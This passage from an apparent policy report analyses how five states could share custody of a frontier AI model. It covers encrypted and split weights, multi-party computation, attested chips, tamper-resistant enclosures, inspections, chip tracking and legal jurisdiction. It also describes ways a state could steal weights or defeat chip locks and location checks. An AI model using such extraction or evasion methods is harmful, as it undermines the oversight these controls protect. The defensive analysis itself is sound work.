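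The same report suggests limiting how much data can leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but an external connection too slow for training gradients. The limit would have to be strict, since Covenant's participants needed no more than 110 megabits a second to upload their updates, and better compression would require a lower one. The connection could still carry text, because 10,000 tokens a second at four bytes each need about 0.3 megabits a second. But the five states could apply such a limit only to chips reserved for running finished models, because it would also block joint training.

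## Dividing the model so that no country holds all of it

A slow external connection makes it hard to smuggle a model out over the network. At 0.3 megabits a second, sending the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model would take more than a year and a half. But A's government can still carry the drives out and run the model on chips without locks, where its partners' keys have no effect. Thirty H100s have enough memory for a model of that size, and at 2025 prices they cost a little under $1 million.

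A's partners can rule this out only if A never has a complete copy that it can read. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) uses the term "shared model governance" for dividing control of a model's training or inference so that neither can happen unless all the parties agree. It discusses splitting the model's parameters, computing on encrypted or secret-shared numbers, and running the model inside hardware that proves what software it is using. A simpler measure, secret sharing of the stored file, protects a model that nobody is running.

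### Sharing a stored model

Secret sharing works for a model's weights as well as for a signing key, but each share would be as large as the model. It is easier to encrypt the model, give every state a copy of the encrypted file, and split only the decryption key, which is a few dozen bytes long. If five states each hold a share of the key and any three shares can rebuild it, one or two states cannot read the weights on their own.

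Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of breaking into each state's store in any year, independently of the others. If all five states keep complete copies, the chance that the thief gets at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226

or about 23%. If the states keep three-of-five shares, the thief needs at least three of them, and the chance falls to

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116

or about 0.1%. Over several years the advantage shrinks, because a thief can keep one share and wait for the next. The states can prevent this by regularly issuing themselves new shares of the same secret, which do not work with the old ones.

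| | Chance of theft in one year | Chance of theft in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Five complete copies | 23% | 72% |
| Three-of-five shares, never renewed | 0.1% | 8% |
| Three-of-five shares, renewed every year | 0.1% | 0.6% |

These figures hold only if the break-ins are independent, which they would not be if all five states used storage software with the same flaw. The calculation also covers only theft, but A, B and C could obtain the model by agreeing to combine their shares.

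The protection ends when the states run the model. An ordinary chip can compute only with the actual weights, so three states have to send their shares to a machine, which then holds the complete model in its memory. If that machine is at one site, the yearly risk of theft is back to 5%. If all five sites run the model, it is back to 23%. Deleting the weights afterwards does not help if someone has already copied them. Secret sharing is therefore useful for backups and for models the states have judged too dangerous to use, but not for a model that serves customers all day.

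### Giving each state some of the layers

A model can also stay divided while it runs. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018), written when networks were much smaller, proposed giving each party a different part of the parameters. In its example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. They exchange results and corrections as in pipeline parallelism, so neither can train or run the model without the other.

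Alice could try to replace Bob's layers by training new ones. Martic and colleagues called this problem "model completion" and asked how much training it would take. They assumed that the attacker had the training data and everything else except the missing parameters, which is a reasonable description of a partner state that helped to build the model. They measured the difficulty as a ratio:

hardness(α) = training needed to restore the model to level α / training originally needed to reach level α

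Here α is the share of the original progress, from an untrained model to the best result, that the attacker wants to recover. A hardness of 0.4 at α = 1 means that full recovery takes 40% of the resources used in the original training. Hardness cannot exceed 1, because an attacker can always train a model from scratch.

Martic and colleagues trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They also trained three programs that learn by trial and error: A3C and Rainbow on Atari video games, and IMPALA on the three-dimensional tasks of DeepMind Lab. They then reset one part of each network, usually a single layer, to random values. In some runs they retrained the whole network, and in others only the reset part. With A3C they also tried larger replacement layers and different random starting values, but neither helped.

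Full recovery took about 40% of the original training in many cases, but partial recovery often took much less. Restoring ResNet50 to 90% of its original progress took 2–15% of the training originally needed to reach that level, depending on which part was missing. The game-playing programs were generally harder to repair than the image classifiers.

The type and position of the missing part mattered more than its size. A3C's first layer held under 1% of its parameters, yet replacing it took 66% as much training as the original model, even with the better method. Replacing a later layer that held 93% of the parameters took 33%. So giving each of the five states a fifth of the parameters would not necessarily give them equal power over the model.

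The experiments also suggest that splitting restrains one state better than it restrains a coalition. Suppose B, C, D and E want to continue without A, and replacing A's layers takes 40% of the compute used in a 90-day run. With four fifths of the chips, they would need 45 days to replace those layers. A would have to replace four fifths of the model with one fifth of the chips, so it would probably need closer to the 450 days that training from scratch would take.

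These numbers are rough because AlexNet had about 26 million parameters, while the model in the example has a trillion, and A's fifth would contain many layers rather than one. Martic and colleagues also warn that their results are upper bounds on the difficulty, since attackers may find faster ways to retrain.

### Parts that stop fitting together

Pluralis-8B is the largest recent model here whose designers split it to keep the weights from its participants. The machines that passed data between its seven stages, which Avraham and colleagues call "trainers", held no weights. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the compression that made this practical over home internet connections. The finished model did nearly as well as a reference model trained in a conventional data centre.

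Participants in the run still had to trust its organiser, Pluralis. Only its machines could average the participants' copies of each stage, so the company handled the weights of all seven stages. Five states would have to average each stage separately, under the control of the state that held it.

A participant could also leave and rejoin until it had collected every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, also from Pluralis, proposes changing the parts regularly so that copies from different times do not fit together. In a simplified case with one number on each side of a border, suppose B multiplies a signal by 6 and C then multiplies it by 0.5, for a combined factor of 3. B picks a random number, say 4, multiplies its weight by 4 to get 24, and tells C to divide its weight by 4, which gives 0.125. The product is still 3. A second change, with the random number 5, makes the weights 120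 and 0.025. A thief who took B's weight before the second change and C's after it would have 24 × 0.025 = 0.6 instead of 3, so the stolen model would give wrong answers.

In a real model the random number is a matrix, which for Llama 3.2 1B has about 4 million entries, far too many to guess. Combining layers from different times made the model perform about as badly as an untrained one, and repairing it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train it from scratch. Changing the parts every 30 seconds added about 3% to the model's response time and 10% to its use of graphics memory.

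This method would protect the five states mainly against espionage, because each state keeps the same layers and has no need to rejoin. A spy would have to take all the parts at nearly the same time. However, a spy who recorded the signals at a border for the same prompt before and after a change could calculate the missing matrix. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes this attack as impractical in a large open network and easy to defend against, but a partner state could submit the same prompt whenever it liked.

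The evidence is also limited to models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, run on a single machine that simulated the network. Other schemes that relied on splitting or shuffling without encryption have proved insecure. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reports that researchers have recovered weights from shuffled models and users' inputs from the signals passed between the parts of split models.

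Splitting the weights also makes safety testing harder, because no state can examine the whole model for hidden faults on its own. The states would need to agree on joint tests and run them through the divided system.

### Computing with numbers that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate with secret-shared numbers without reassembling them. Suppose a weight is 7, and three states hold shares of 20, −4 and −9, which add up to 7. To multiply the weight by 3, each state multiplies its own share by 3. The results, 60, −12 and −27, add up to 21, and no state has learned the weight. Real systems use random numbers from a fixed range, so that a state can't infer anything about the weight from its own share.

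Multiplying two secret numbers is harder because the states have to exchange messages. The steps between a model's matrix multiplications, such as turning scores into probabilities, take many rounds of messages and cause most of the delay. Each round takes longer when the states' computers are farther apart.

Homomorphic encryption avoids these exchanges. The states encrypt the weights in a form that a computer can add and multiply without decrypting them. The answer is also encrypted, and the states can divide the key among themselves so that reading it requires their consent. This method needs much more computation and produces much larger files. In 2018, Martic and colleagues estimated that a multiplication took over 1,000 times the normal resources with homomorphic encryption and over 24 times with multi-party computation. They ruled out both methods for training large networks.

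Researchers have since run language models with both techniques, but very slowly. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA, a three-party system, took about five minutes to produce each token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take three and a half days. *Cerium* (2025) needed 241 seconds to produce the first token from an encrypted 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia B200 chip. That is about 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds needed without encryption. Eight chips cut the time to 43 seconds.

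Small models are faster but still demanding. *FuseFSS* (2026) took about three seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-large, a 2018 language model with about 340 million parameters. The two servers exchanged 2.4 gigabytes of data and used 37 gigabytes of key material prepared for that one calculation. Adding participants slows the work further. In tests on small networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the delay from under a second to several seconds, not counting communication time between sites.

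Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems and found that the largest model anyone had run with conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024 that still stood in July 2026. They project that a 70-billion-parameter model would need minutes to hours per token. The reported speeds are hard to compare because the systems protect different things on different hardware. Das and colleagues considered only one of the 1,891 possible pairs directly comparable. But even if the speeds were off by a factor of two or three, none of the systems would be fast enough for a frontier model.

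Many of these systems also solve a different problem from the one the five states face. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that processed a 128-token prompt in about six minutes on one H100, but it encrypted the user's input and not the weights. That encryption protects a patient's records from a cloud company, for example, but a government that seized the server would still get the model.

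Most systems also assume that every participant follows the protocol and, at worst, tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives. Das and colleagues count only four of the 62 that are designed to protect against participants that cheat. A state that decided to break the agreement could send false results, so the five states would need this stronger but slower protection.

### Releasing weights only to attested chips

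The remaining method allows a complete copy to exist, but only inside a chip. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The states would encrypt the model and divide the key among themselves. To load the model, a chip in A would send each state an attestation of the software it was running. States that approved of the software would send their shares of the key, encrypted so that only the protected area could open them. The chip would then rebuild the key and decrypt the model inside the protected area.

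A's staff would see only encrypted data going in and out, and signs of activity such as the chip's power use. They could switch the chip off, but could not change the software without losing access to the key. Inside the protected area the chip works on unencrypted data, so it avoids the huge slowdown of encrypted computation, though it still has to encrypt and decrypt whatever crosses the boundary.

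The method gives the other states a say when they release the key, but not each time somebody uses the model. If A cuts the connection after the key is released, the chip can keep answering prompts until it restarts, unless the software requires regular renewals. The method also depends on a lock that A's engineers can attack in private, and if they broke the lock on a machine with the complete model, they would get the whole model. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues described shared governance through such hardware as hypothetical and called for a demonstration.

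| Method | What one state sees | What it can do alone | Overhead | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret-shared storage | An encrypted file and one share of the key | Delete its copy | Extra storage | Any size, because the model is not running |
| Divided layers | Its own layers and the signals at their borders | Stop the model or retrain the missing layers | Delays between countries, plus about 3% if the parts keep changing | 8.6 billion parameters (Avraham and colleagues) |
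| Multi-party computation | Numbers that look random | Stop the model | About 5 minutes per token with 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters (Das and colleagues) |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted numbers, if the weights are encrypted | Stop the model | About 12,000 times slower in *Cerium* | 8 billion parameters, with only the input encrypted (Fan and colleagues) |
| Attested hardware | Encrypted data and power use | Switch the chips off, or take the weights by breaking the lock | Encrypting data at the chip's boundary | None for shared governance as of 2024 (Reuel and colleagues) |

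The states could combine attested hardware with divided layers. Each country's chips would hold only that country's fifth of the model, in a protected area. If country A broke the protection on its own chips, it would get only a fifth of the weights. For a frontier model this looks more practical than encrypted computation, though sending every token through five countries would still cause delays.

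### Copying the model without its weights

A model has to give answers to be useful, and the answers reveal some of what it can do. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. If A's users received 10,000 tokens a second from the joint model, A could collect about 315 billion tokens in a year. Pluralis-8B was trained on 500 billion. With those answers, A might train a model that is good enough for the use its partners wanted to prevent, though not an exact copy.

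In one of Martic and colleagues' experiments, a record of a model's past behaviour made the model easier to rebuild. When they reset the second or third layer of Rainbow, a program that plays Atari games, full recovery took about 70% of the original training. It took about 39% when they kept the program's record of recent games. A state that had saved the joint model's answers might get similar help in replacing the layers it lacked, although playing Atari games is very different from writing text.

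The states could limit how many answers each country receives and look for suspicious patterns in its prompts. They could also withhold the model's probabilities for each possible next word, which attackers can use to reconstruct parts of the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* cites earlier work that recovered one layer of a language model through a limited number of queries. But stricter limits would make the model less useful to the countries that had paid for it.

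Knowledge of how the model was made is harder to divide. If A's researchers know the design, the training data and the settings that worked, A can skip most of the experiments. It could then train its own version on its fifth of the cluster within 450 days, or sooner with better algorithms or a private cluster. Dividing the weights can therefore delay A by at most 450 days.

Secrecy between the states about training methods would conflict with the purpose of the keys, because B's experts have to examine a training program before B signs for it. Once they understand the program, their government could use the same methods at home.

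## Trusting a lock on hardware that someone else holds

Signatures, operating licences and encrypted weights restrain state A only as long as A cannot break into the 240,000 chips on its territory. A has unlimited time and national laboratories that can take a chip apart layer by layer. The other four key-holders are abroad and have to rely on attestations, inspectors and their intelligence agencies to find out whether it has done so.

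Petrie and Aarne judge that a state could probably break even the best sealed enclosures, though doing so would be very hard. They cannot estimate what each additional chip would cost the attacker. That cost matters a lot because A would need many thousands of unlocked chips to train a frontier model but only about thirty to run a finished one with a trillion parameters.

### Resistance, response and evidence

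A tamper-resistant enclosure is difficult to open. A tamper-responsive one also detects the attempt and then erases its secret keys or destroys the chip. A tamper-evident one may not keep an attacker out, but it retains traces an inspector can find later, like the broken seal on a medicine bottle.

Designers can detect an intrusion by embedding a fine conducting mesh in the enclosure's walls and continuously measuring its electrical properties, which change if the mesh is cut or bent. Other sensors pick up unusual temperatures or radiation, and a battery keeps them all running if A switches off the power. If the sensors detect an attack, a charged capacitor can send a destructive voltage through the chip. Petrie and Aarne also suggest antifuses, tiny gaps that a high voltage closes permanently. A chip could contain thousands of them and work only while the right ones stayed open. Manufacturers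 could add capacitors to existing boards, but antifuses have to be designed into the chip.

Another type of enclosure needs no battery because the chip derives its secret key from measurements of the enclosure's physical irregularities. If A cuts the wall, the measurements change, and the chip can no longer produce the key it needs to sign attestations or decrypt data. However, generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

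In April 2025, only four devices had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard, and all were sold by IBM or a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. These devices protect small cryptographic processors, whereas an Nvidia B200 AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air or liquid through while keeping an attacker's tools out. Designers could make this easier by sealing a whole rack of chips together, but a single break would then expose all of them, and technicians could not replace a faulty chip without opening the seal. Petrie and Aarne propose sealing in some spare chips to deal with such faults.

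Tamper response also puts honest owners' chips at risk. If one chip in 10,000 wrongly destroyed itself each year, a cluster of 1.2 million H100s would lose 120 chips, worth about $3.75 million. The states could tolerate that loss. A fault that made thousands of chips destroy themselves at once would be much more serious, and A might suspect that one of its partners could trigger it on purpose.

### Why evidence might be enough

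Ansari argues that the right standard for a lock depends on the attacker. Commercial firms would mostly attack software, and existing protections such as signed firmware can largely deal with those attacks. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack some chips physically. He thinks a lock against either group only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance.

Some states have laboratories that could defeat the lock on almost any individual chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a very capable state to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. He therefore asks for tamper evidence when the adversary is a state, and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which accounts for nuclear material and inspects the places that hold it. A government that attacked its own chips would run a high risk of discovery.

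Suppose A had 100 laboratory teams and each could unlock one chip a day. Unlocking all 240,000 chips would take them six and a half years, giving an inspector plenty of time to notice, but they could unlock thirty within the first day. The rate is invented, but the contrast holds for any attack that works on one chip at a time. Aarne and Petrie similarly judge that secretly training a model would take a large number of compromised chips, while extracting a finished model might take only one.

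Tamper evidence is also of little use against a government that no longer cares about being discovered. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert attackers, whom traces of tampering deter, from overt ones, who can be stopped only by a chip that disables itself first. If A announces that it is leaving the agreement and sends in the army, its partners will know without inspecting the seals. Ansari's standard is therefore reasonable for catching secret cheating on large training runs, but the states would also need tamper response to guard against an open seizure or the theft of a model.

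### Confidential computing in 2026

The closest product on the market is confidential computing, which runs work inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment. Nvidia's H100 has one on the AI chip itself. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each chip at the factory, and the chip uses them to sign attestations. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on ways to use these signatures to prove how a developer trained a model. But the operator can still run other software without leaving such a record, so the partners could verify recorded training but couldn't control what else the chips run.

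Support for groups of chips has developed slowly. By April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia had released an early version that worked within one server but not across several. A year later, Ansari wrote that the technology did not yet support work spread over multiple GPUs. He did not consider it ready to attest a complete frontier run, which would require the protection to work across thousands of chips at once. His claim about multiple GPUs relied on an older paper by Petrie and colleagues, however, and TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the newer Blackwell chips have expanded security and attestation functions, so he may understate what current chips can do.

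Encryption would use little of the chips' capacity. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fast links to neighbouring chips would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power. Encrypting only its traffic with the wider network would take about 0.5%.

Physical security is the greater obstacle. Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken commercial versions of confidential computing. A RAND report that Ansari quotes found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia built those features to keep a cloud company's customers separate from one another, where the building's owner is usually not the enemy. Between states, Petrie and Aarne propose using confidential computing until better hardware is developed, backed up by tamper-evident seals, intelligence work and independent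 sensors.

### A lock that rivals could both accept

Even a strong lock doesn't protect B if A's engineers built a secret way around it. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A similar weakness in a guarantee processor would let A break the rules while the attestations still showed compliance.

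Publishing the design would let experts from all five states look for such flaws. Open projects like OpenTitan and Caliptra already offer security components that anyone can inspect. Public review works best for software and digital logic, parts of which engineers can prove correct mathematically. Engineers have no comparable way to prove that an enclosure is secure, and manufacturers often keep the details of their enclosures secret.

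Aarne and Petrie therefore think the enclosure especially may need a new design that the rivals develop together. The designers would have to justify every choice to their counterparts, which makes a deliberate weakness harder to hide. Joint design takes longer than approving an existing product, so Aarne and Petrie expect the states to begin with an interim standard based on current technology.

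If the rivals can't work together, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A secret flaw in one processor would be useless unless the other had a matching flaw. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result if they believed the two weren't colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the device's cost. The processors would still need an enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps made by putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

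A two-of-two voting rule built into the hardware would let either bloc stop every chip in the cluster by making its own processor disagree.

The blocs could also make enclosures for each other. If A and B belonged to one bloc and C and D to the other, C and D would supply the enclosures for A's chips and would want to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs make guarantee processors for each other, because a hidden flaw in the licence check might let the manufacturer shut down its rival's chips.

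### Watching the factory

The factory could still make chips that differ from the agreed design. Ansari considers this the most serious threat from a state, because one change during manufacturing can affect an entire production run, while a laboratory has to open finished chips one at a time.

Aarne and Petrie propose that every production site have a representative of each major bloc, cameras, and strict control over who may enter. Some of the machines could be locked so that they make only the approved guarantee processor unless an international official authorises a change. Someone other than the manufacturer would test each processor at a testing centre chosen at random for it. The organisers would also invite intelligence agencies to try to corrupt the process and reward any that succeeded.

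Finished devices would then go to customers at random. If A's agents slipped 1,000 faulty devices into the production run for the joint cluster, only about 200 would end up in A. The other 800 would go to its partners, whose inspectors might find them.

Before delivery, inspectors would take a random sample for much closer examination, including detailed images of the circuits. If they sample a share p of the devices, each compromised device has a chance of 1 − p of escaping the sample. The chance of catching at least one of m compromised devices is therefore

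1 − (1 − p)^m

With 1,000 compromised devices and a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. (A footnote by Aarne and Petrie describes the formula as the chance of sampling none, but they use the result correctly.) The calculation assumes that examining a compromised device always reveals the flaw. If it does so only half the time, the 1 in 1,000 in the formula becomes 1 in 2,000.

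| Compromised devices | 1 in 1,000 sampled | 1 in 1,000 sampled, half of flaws found | 1 in 100 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | More than 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 92% | More than 99.9% |

Sampling would thus give good protection against a plot large enough to support a big training run, but almost none against a single device meant for stealing a model. If inspection ruined every device examined, sampling 1 in 1,000 chips from a cluster of 1.2 million H100s would cost about $37.5 million. Sampling 1 in 100 would cost about $375 million and still miss a single compromised device 99 times out of 100.

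### Inspectors and a register of chips

After delivery, A's partners would need to know which chips A has and where they are. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of AI chips, data centres, chip factories and chipmaking equipment, with random visits to check the entries. The states could do without a register only if the locks were perfect and always blocked forbidden work, and if there were no unlocked chips to worry about. Aarne and Petrie do not expect these conditions to hold when states first rely on the technology.

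Repeated inspections can detect tampering even if each one samples few chips. Suppose A has secretly altered 1,000 of its 240,000 chips and inspectors examine 240 chosen at random each month. They have a 63% chance of examining an altered chip in the first month, 95% within three months and 99.8% within six. A would have to make its alterations undetectable to inspectors, since removing the altered chips would leave gaps in the register. Chips could also log when they lose power, so that A would have to explain any period when someone might have been working on them. Broken chips would go to a trusted facility for destruction.

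Permanent inspectors would shorten the delay between an alteration and its discovery. If each of the four partners kept one inspector on duty at A's site around the clock, and each post took five people to fill, the site would need 20 foreign inspectors. All five sites would need 100. This is a small expense compared with $37.5 billion of chips. A's security services would probably watch the inspectors at its site closely. Cameras could do part of the job if the states made sure the cameras did not reveal what the chips were computing.

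Inspectors can count only the chips they know about. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to search for the rest, for example by looking for unexplained new buildings in satellite images or for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits.

### Location by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server measures how long this takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, a reply after t milliseconds puts the chip no more than

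300 × t / 2 kilometres

from the server. A reply after four milliseconds means that the chip is within 600 kilometres. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The private key is the weak point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that if A extracts the key, another computer can answer from the declared site while the chip is somewhere else.

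The method also works better for catching smugglers than for monitoring a host state. If someone moves a chip 2,000 kilometres from the server, its reply takes at least 13 milliseconds. But if A moves its chips to a secret site 50 kilometres away, the round trip through optical fibre may grow by only half a millisecond, which normal variation in network traffic could hide. A's partners would need cameras and inspectors at the declared site to notice that move.

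Nvidia already sells chips that support remote monitoring through its Fleet Intelligence software, which collects measurements such as power use, temperature and network delay. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese news report, the chip signs these measurements with a certificate from the factory and sends them to Nvidia's servers for checking. At its launch, the software was optional and could not switch chips off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that it would do little against smuggling because operators could decline it.

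Nvidia has since made the software harder to decline. It first required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Around the start of December 2026, it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (AI-focused cloud companies) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery, but has not announced penalties for customers who refuse. If all those GPUs were H100s, they would amount to about a twelfth of the five-state cluster.

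### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require some form of tracking. In May 2025, members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make manufacturers build location checks into AI chips before exporting them (Reuters, 2025). A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August would still require every covered chip to allow its location to be verified within a year after the law takes effect.

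Later drafts gave the government more choice. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a committee text from March 2026 that would also accept "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips before a predictable inspection. The objection is sound because the sampling calculations above work only if A cannot tell which chips the inspectors will examine or when.

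The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Still, Nvidia's own software is good evidence that at least approximate tracking works.

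By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the bill. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the act with lawmakers but had not endorsed it.

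The act would help the United States track its exported chips, but it would do little to divide custody. It covers chips abroad but not those in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is located. One government and the companies it regulates would also control the checks. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location tracking could give Washington a hidden way into the chips, which Nvidia denies. For a joint cluster, the five states would have to run the location servers together or each run its own.

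### The chips that have no locks

None of the AI chips in use today has a guarantee processor or the circuits for multi-party licences. Epoch AI's count of very large sites implies that the world has roughly 44 million H100-equivalents, 37 times as many as the five-state cluster.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that locked chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace chips without locks. Manufacturers would first need one to four years to build locks into all the leading designs. An Epoch AI analysis of Nvidia's sales suggests that the older generation would then stay useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new one launched. If chip production grew more slowly, the old chips would stay competitive for longer.

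Ansari cites a timetable of 18 months to four years for development and about four more years for adoption. Manufacturers that began in January 2027 would then finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both depend on the leading manufacturers being willing to do the work. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that the technology should be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but a year later Ansari still classed it as needing research and development.

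Every year of delay leaves more unlocked chips in the world. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales have since 2024, it would rise from 44 million H100-equivalents to about 170 million during 18 months spent developing the lock. If every new chip had a lock from then on and growth continued, the unlocked share would fall to 40% after one year and less than 3% after four. But key-holders would still be unable to stop the roughly 170 million H100-equivalents of older chips until those chips wore out.

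Retrofitting could reduce that number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on guarantee processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Aarne and Petrie would first take a census of chips from manufacturers' sales records. They expect it to find most of the chips, since a fairly small number of companies own them, but they concede that governments could order companies to falsify their records. They would exempt consumer graphics cards because they think inspectors and intelligence agencies would notice anyone who collected enough for a large cluster.

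Very few manufacturers need to cooperate for new chips to be fitted with locks, but Ansari warns that this may not last. China is investing heavily in its own production. If it can make competitive chips in large numbers before the locks are ready, the other states will need China's agreement to put locks on them.

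## Which governments can already command a data centre

Until chips have locks that several states control, custody of a data centre depends largely on which governments can give lawful orders to the people who run it. The host state always can. Other governments can if the operating company or its suppliers are subject to their laws.

### Territory, nationality and the origin of the chips

A government can have legal power over a data centre because of the centre's location, its operator's nationality, or the origin of its chips and software.

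International law lets a state apply its laws to what happens within its borders. A court in the host country can therefore order a search of a data centre, whoever owns it, and the police can physically enter the building to carry out the order.

A state may also regulate its own companies when they act abroad. A French company running a data centre in Brazil still has to obey French law. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, call this a "jurisdictional hook". They caution that control depends not only on a legal claim but also on whether the government can enforce its orders and whether the company cooperates. France could fine the company or prosecute its directors, but it could not send police into Brazil.

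Export controls can give a government some power over a data centre that is neither on its territory nor run by one of its companies. Ansari describes US restrictions on AI chips above certain performance thresholds, under categories 3A090 and 4A090 of the US control list. American rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so the US government can decide whether a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan may go to a customer in India.

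In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu measure a country's "compute sovereignty" by how much AI compute is on its territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors. They studied nine cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, and found AI chips in 132 of them, across 33 countries. Only 24 countries had hardware for training AI. The study covers public clouds, so it misses clusters that developers build for themselves.

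A country can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If American companies run data centres in Poland with Nvidia chips, Poland has the territory, while the United States has the operating companies and the chip supplier.

### Who operates 775 data-centre projects

Richardson and colleagues looked for data-centre projects in 193 countries outside the United States and found 775 in 123 countries. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, then checked the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. The projects include existing and planned sites and are worth $360 billion in total. The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided its cloud services. Few projects had public chip counts, so they used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

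| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies outside China | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Chinese companies inside China | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| Domestic companies elsewhere | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate less than a fifth of the projects, but their projects are larger, so they account for nearly half of the investment. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share of investment at about 53%. They seem to count Chinese companies inside China as foreign, and without those companies the share is about 49%.

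The main weakness is that 36% of the investment has no known operator, so the American share of the sample could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. The researchers also warn that public information about China is scarce. They searched for "sovereign" computing projects, which may have favoured government-backed projects over commercial ones, and their search ended before the construction boom of 2025 and 2026.

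To estimate Washington's worldwide reach, Richardson and colleagues start from a figure of 54% for the share of data-centre capacity inside the United States and add the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

Epoch AI's newer figure of 72% for AI compute would raise the result to 85%, or to 81% if American companies operated nothing in China, which has about 10% of the world's AI compute. These percentages describe how much compute the American government could claim authority over. In practice, it might be able to command much less, especially if host states resisted.

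More recent evidence also points to heavy dependence on American firms. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index by a Washington think tank, tracks more than 170 national AI projects. More than three fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of these involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have American involvement. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects. But the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after April 2026, which may mean dependence is starting to fall.

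American companies have responded by selling "sovereign" services that promise customers more local control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI can increase domestic control of infrastructure but often change the form of a country's dependence. A government that buys such a service therefore needs to know who can still change the software and who holds the administrators' passwords.

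### Conditions on an export licence

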